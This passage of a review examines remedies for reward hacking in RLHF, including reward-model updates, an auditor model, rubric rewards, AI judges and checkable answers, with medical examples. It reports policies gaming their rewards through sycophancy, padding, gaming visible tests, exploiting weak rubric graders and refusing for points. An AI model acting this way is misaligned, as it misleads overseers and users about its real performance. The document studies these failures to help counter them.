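For InstructGPT and Llama 2, developers collected new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Of the forms of updating described here, only this one adds new human judgement about the policy's latest mistakes, but it also needs the most expert time. At the median pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, 1,000 comparisons would take 32 hours per round, or 96 hours with three votes on each.

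Huang and colleagues, who described the policy that learned to apologise persistently, propose a way to update a reward model without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity as well as its text. After each training step, the reward model scores a group of answers to the same prompt. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring one. The update changes only the reward model's final layer and the part that reads the policy's activity, which keeps the amount of computation low.

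With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 29.5 to 35.6 per cent and made answers about 9 per cent shorter. Updating the final layer without using the policy's internal activity raised the win rate to 32.0 per cent. In a similar experiment, replacing that activity with random noise gave worse results than ordinary training, so the activity seems to contain useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons labelled by a language model also rose, from 72.3 per cent to 77 or 79 per cent, depending on the policy.

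R2M seems less promising for correcting errors in specialised fields, because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it ranks a persuasive but wrong diagnosis first, the next update trains it to prefer that diagnosis more strongly. Its accuracy still improved on general chat, where it was already right most of the time, but this is weaker evidence that R2M would help in a field where the reward model is often wrong.

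### Can a second model catch exploitation?

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train an auditor to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. In the first stage, one policy learns to exploit the reward model while the auditor learns to tell its answers from good ones, using the reward model's internal activity. In the second stage, the auditor reduces the reward of suspicious answers while a new policy trains. If $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, the reward becomes

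$$r_{\text{audited}} = r\,A^{\gamma}$$

In tests on high-scoring answers, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4 per cent. The formula requires positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The ensemble in this experiment averaged its members' scores and did not use pessimism.

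| | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with an ensemble | PPO with the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| Length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 219 | 157 |
| Programs that gamed the visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Programs that passed hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% |

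The auditor removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. The ensemble reduced sycophancy too, but lost more than a third of that gain.

An auditor trained on one kind of exploit does not always detect another. Auditors trained on sycophancy were fairly good at detecting length exploits, and vice versa, but both were only slightly better than chance at detecting programs that gamed their tests. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect an auditor trained on general chat to detect medical exploits.

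Training a medical auditor would require examples of answers known to be good. Beigi and colleagues took these from existing preference data and checked them against measures of true performance. In medicine, experts would often have to do that check, though they wouldn't need to make new comparisons. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor also can't correct errors that come from the preference data itself.

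### Can AI agents find the remedies?

Choosing and tuning these methods takes machine-learning expertise, which AI agents can increasingly supply. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on a larger scale. Its agents proposed training methods and data for small open models, evaluated them on safety benchmarks and used the results to improve the next attempt.

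*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that its AI agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. The conditions were unequal, because the agents could repeatedly test and revise their methods, while each researcher had up to eight hours to devise one method without feedback. The result is still useful to a small team, which could run such agents but might struggle to hire 28 researchers.

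The agents' success depends on a benchmark that measures the failure. Sycophancy has several, but most medical specialties have no comparable test of whether a model leaves out an important warning, and experts would have to build one. If the benchmark is a poor measure, the agents may optimise against another flawed proxy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger in alignment research that people find hard to check, where the work can look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

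### Which remedies suit a team with few expert labels?

The table compares the requirements of each remedy with the evidence for it.

| Remedy | New expert labels | Other requirements | Policy trained in the tests | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic ensemble | None | Several reward models, preferably with different base models | Yes, on general tasks | Errors that all the models share |
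| Bayesian reward model | None | A modified reward model | Yes, on general tasks | Consistent errors in the labels |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | Several per item | An ensemble | Only in grid worlds and simulated robots | Errors on which everyone agrees |
| Paraphrase term | None, but experts should check a sample | A language model to write paraphrases | Yes, on general tasks | Errors unrelated to wording |
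| Crome | None, but experts should check a sample | A language model that knows the field | No | Errors the language model cannot recognise |
| HARVE | About 20 pairs per type of error, plus some for choosing $\alpha$ | Access to the reward model's weights | No | Errors nobody has identified |
| New comparisons during training | Yes, in every round | Repeated training of the reward model | Yes, on general tasks | Errors the experts miss |
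| R2M | None | Access to the internal activity of the policy | Yes, on general tasks | Errors the reward model reinforces |
| Auditor | Experts may need to verify good answers | Access to the internal activity of the reward model | Yes, on general tasks | Errors in the preference data |
| Automated research | Enough to build a benchmark | AI agents and computing power | Yes, on general failures | Failures the benchmark does not measure |

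None of these experiments trained a policy for a specialised field. HARVE comes closest in subject, but its tests covered only the reward model. The nearest evidence from a trained policy comes from Kim and colleagues, who used DPO to train medical image models on pairs that differed in one clinical detail. These pairs resemble Crome's rewrites, and training on them raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy by about 7 points. This kind of data is therefore a reasonable first choice when experts can say which details matter.

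After each fix, a team also needs to test for the opposite error. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made answers shorter but more overconfident, and penalising overconfidence could just as easily produce a model that never gives a definite answer.

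## Can rubrics, AI judges or checkable answers replace expert comparisons?

Rubrics, AI judges and checkable answers can replace many expert comparisons, but experts are still needed, and reward hacking usually moves to the new grading method. A policy trained on a rubric can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out or the grader misreads, and a policy trained on checkable answers can exploit the check. But a developer can read and correct a written criterion, which is much harder to do with a reward model's score.

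### How does a rubric become a reward?

Experts write criteria for a question and give each one a weight, positive for something a good answer contains and negative for a mistake. During training, a language model acts as the grader. It reads each of the policy's answers and marks every criterion as present (1) or absent (0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks like this:

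$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the grader's mark. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises when an answer includes something desirable or avoids a listed mistake.

Suppose a 52-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes has had chest tightness for three hours. Her troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, has risen from 7 to 11 ng/L in two hours, just below the upper limit of 12. Her doctor asks how to assess her risk with the EDACS scoring system. Answer A explains the system clearly, calls her low-risk and recommends discharge with close follow-up. Answer B is a blunt note to repeat the troponin test before deciding anything. The case and the first two criteria below come from a physician-written task reproduced in *RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The other two criteria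 and both answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a third troponin test | +10 | No | Yes |
| Overconfidently calls her risk low | −9 | Yes | No |
| Explains how EDACS works | +3 | Yes | No |
| Is clearly organised | +2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 5/24 = 0.21 | 19/24 = 0.79 |

A hurried annotator comparing the two could easily choose A, which looks more thorough, and a reward model would learn from that choice. The rubric scores A lower because its weights set in advance how much a good explanation is worth relative to a missed test. Real models make A's mistake too, as when Qwen3.6-27B told the doctor that the woman was low-risk and could go home.

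Experts can also choose the criteria, and a model can learn from comparisons how to weigh them. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, did this for summaries of product reviews. Experts from an online shop chose seven features of a good summary, including conciseness, coverage of the reviewers' opinions and absence of invented details. A language model scored each summary on these features, and a small neural network learned to combine the scores into one reward. Because the network's input was seven numbers rather than a whole text, the researchers could train it on just 940 expert comparisons. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the previous best system 68 per cent of the time.

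Nath and colleagues report a 21-fold reduction in labels by comparing their 940 labels with the roughly 20,000 in the smallest public datasets. Those datasets cover other tasks, and the team did not train an ordinary reward model on product reviews, so the actual reduction is unknown. A reward built from seven features also can't penalise a fault that none of the seven measures.

### Did physicians' rubrics produce a better medical model?

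Before using rubrics as rewards, Lyu and colleagues piloted supervised fine-tuning. They took HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics, and set aside 2,000 for testing. For each of the other 3,000, GPT-5.1 wrote three answers with the rubric in view, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to imitate them. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3 to about 52 per cent, but its score on the held-out questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the model was memorising the rubrics. They didn't run reinforcement learning on the same split, so the pilot doesn't show that rubric rewards would have generalised any better.

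The main experiment trained the same model with GRPO on the 7,034 questions that the 111 physicians had worked on. Another Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, graded its answers. HealthBench Hard is a more difficult subset of the benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | Questions | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 5.2% | 40.6% |
| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 7,034 | 21.2% | 46.9% |
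| Drafts revised by physicians | 7,034 | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| Generated from reusable principles | 7,034 | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| Generated from reusable principles | 23,906 | 27.2% | 52.9% |

The physicians' revisions account for only 1.7 of the 17.7 points gained on the hard questions, but 4.1 of the 10.4 gained overall. The physicians also contributed to the unrevised drafts, because GPT-5.1 had access to their preferences between pairs of answers when it wrote them. The experiment has no condition in which the drafts were written without those preferences.

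The principles are the most useful result for a team with little expert time. Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria from the finished rubrics and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles. Each principle applies to a level of urgency, a degree of uncertainty, a type of user or one of 21 types of task. For example, when a patient needs an in-person examination, the answer should state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definite diagnosis. For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria.

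This added 16,872 questions whose rubrics no physician wrote or checked. The physicians reported 632 hours of work, or about 1.6 minutes for each of the 23,906 questions in total, although those hours may not include their time on the principles. With computing power held constant, results improved as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains below 5,000. Broad coverage therefore seems to help more than repeated training on a few carefully annotated cases.

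Other models have scored higher on HealthBench Hard. Lyu and colleagues' larger, 30-billion-parameter model scored 33.4 per cent, slightly above the 31.6 per cent they report for OpenAI's o3. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.7 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The team had language models write the medical questions, criteria and answers, then trained a reward model to score each aspect of quality separately. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 tasks written by physicians, Dai and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.303 out of 1, above DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.282 but below Kimi-K2.6 and Grok-4.3.

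### What do policies exploit in a rubric?

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy gets credit it doesn't deserve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were judged unmet by all three panel models.

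| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader just as much.

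In 36 per cent of 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35 per cent, the grader assumed something that the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted a related claim in place of the exact one. In the chest-pain example, a careless grader might treat "close follow-up" as a recommendation for a third troponin test, which would raise answer A's reward from 0.21 to 0.63. If the grader also missed the overconfident claim, A would score 1.00 and beat the safe answer. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Splitting compound criteria into single facts should prevent some of these mistakes and takes little expert time.

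A better grader doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the strong grader, three AI models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

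The likely cause is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Although experts can list what an answer should contain, they can't list every way it might be wrong. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding relevant-looking claims. Language models wrote these rubrics, but the human-written ones in HealthBench also put most of their weight, 76 per cent, on including things.

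No human compared the answers, so the AI judges may have exaggerated the decline, for example by penalising long answers. Still, the strongly graded medical model kept improving on HealthBench while AI judges without a rubric rated its answers as worse than before, so a higher HealthBench score may not mean better answers. The rise from 5.2 to 22.9 per cent in Lyu and colleagues' experiment likewise shows that the model met more of the benchmark's criteria, not that physicians would prefer its answers. Their model also improved from 15.0 to 39.7 per cent on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a general test that uses an AI judge. Their training usually stopped within about 20 steps, which probably left less opportunity for hacking than the hundreds of steps in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

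### Can a developer detect or prevent rubric hacking?

The simplest check is to regrade a sample of answers with a stronger model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, on questions unlike those in training, and tracks how many criteria the training grader accepts but the stronger one rejects. To limit hacking, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. Leaving out criteria could be risky for a short medical rubric. If a step left out both safety criteria in the chest-pain example, answer A would score 1 and answer B would score 0. A medical team should probably keep such criteria in every step.

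*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases so they could see when a policy started to exploit them. They used this set-up to test an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Developers can use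 it to decide when to stop training against a weak grader. But the panel used the same rubric, so neither measure would reveal that the rubric had left something out.

An expert therefore has to read the trained model's answers without consulting the rubric, note what is wrong and add the missing criteria. This takes far less time than labelling thousands of comparisons, but the expert has to repeat it whenever training changes the policy's behaviour.

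### When do AI judges agree with experts?

AI judges do best when the question is narrow. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a panel of AI judges on individual criteria in medicine and science. Each judge scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement with human graders that combines missed and false detections, about as high as humans score with one another. Choosing the better of two whole answers is harder. The best judge of medical images in Ding and colleagues' benchmark matched practitioners 69 per cent of the time, although the best judge of Chinese legal answers reached 87 per cent on pairs with a clear winner.

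A smaller grader can be almost as good as a much larger one. Lyu and colleagues compared Qwen models with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 rubric judgements. Agreement rose from 76.4 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 87.6 per cent with 32 billion, but only to 87.9 per cent with 235 billion. Because this is agreement with another AI model, a hospital would still need physicians to grade a sample to check the grader. If the grader matches the physicians 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 400 judgements is enough to measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points.

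AI judges do much worse when nobody can easily check which answer is right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

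With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points, and nearly all the models were statistically close to chance. Accuracy also seemed to depend on the type of pair. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

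As judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model may also learn to please AI judges. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

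Baig and colleagues relied on human judgement because there are many questions in AI safety on which no program can measure progress. Their results suggest that AI judges may be least dependable where expert comparisons are hardest to replace by other means.

TASTE also shows how much work it can take to get reliable expert labels. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they agreed on 68 per cent of the choices they felt strongly about, and agreement reached 77 per cent only with the filter for large score differences. A policy trained against an AI judge can exploit any preference the judge doesn't share with experts, and finding those preferences requires reliable expert labels.

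### Which expert tasks have checkable answers?

A verifiable reward needs a correct answer established in advance and a program that can recognise it however the policy phrases it. Passing the check must also require doing the task properly. Dose calculations and multiple-choice questions meet these conditions fairly well, but treatment plans and legal opinions usually don't, because several answers may be acceptable and the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion.

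When a check covers only part of the task, training may improve only that part. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about charts, using a reward based only on the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

The study also tested more detailed checks on a task where the model had to answer or refuse a question about an image. The simplest reward gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the image showed, so the model could earn more by refusing. An AI judge classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking. Adding points for words that also appeared in a reference answer reduced this to 25.5 per cent.

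Yao and colleagues then added points for mentioning things visible in the image, and hacking rose to 27.7 per cent. A policy can earn these points by naming objects without using them to answer the question. The increase is only about 7 of 320 test answers, but hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes, so the increase is probably not due to chance.

On the chart questions, the researchers used an AI judge to check whether answers were based on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that visual checks help only when the checker is reliable. This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison changes the task as well as the checker. The same AI model was also both the training judge and the final evaluator, so the policy may have learned to score well with that particular model.

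Free-text diagnosis is partly checkable. Hospital records contain a diagnosis for each patient, but an exact text match would reject "heart attack" when the record says "myocardial infarction". Dai and colleagues therefore used a mixed reward for training on rare diseases. Exact matching supplied 20 per cent of the maximum, an AI judge 55 per cent, similarity to the recorded diagnosis 5 per cent, and putting the answer in a box the remaining 20 per cent. Even a completely wrong diagnosis in a box would earn at least 0.28 out of 1. GRPO reduces the effect of this minimum because it compares answers to the same question, so the points for the box cancel out once every answer has one.

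The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 2,452 new cases rose from 33.4 to 51.6 per cent. The best result from GPT-5.6, which had no special training for the task, was 39.9 per cent. But when the model was trained on only the labelled hospital cases, its accuracy reached 46.3 per cent and then fell to 13.3. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues had a copy of the model keep writing new questions from medical literature, with more on the topics the model in training was getting wrong. Clinicians didn't have to label these questions, but no program could confirm the answers. When another language model checked a sample against medical references, it judged 84 per cent of the accepted questions valid. Clinicians would need to review at least a sample to learn whether the remaining errors follow a pattern.

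Better diagnosis did not make the model better at other clinical work. On HealthBench Professional, which includes consultations and medical writing, the version with 51.6 per cent diagnostic accuracy scored 0.280, slightly below the original model's 0.291. A version without the initial supervised training scored 0.303, but its diagnostic accuracy was only 35.0 per cent.
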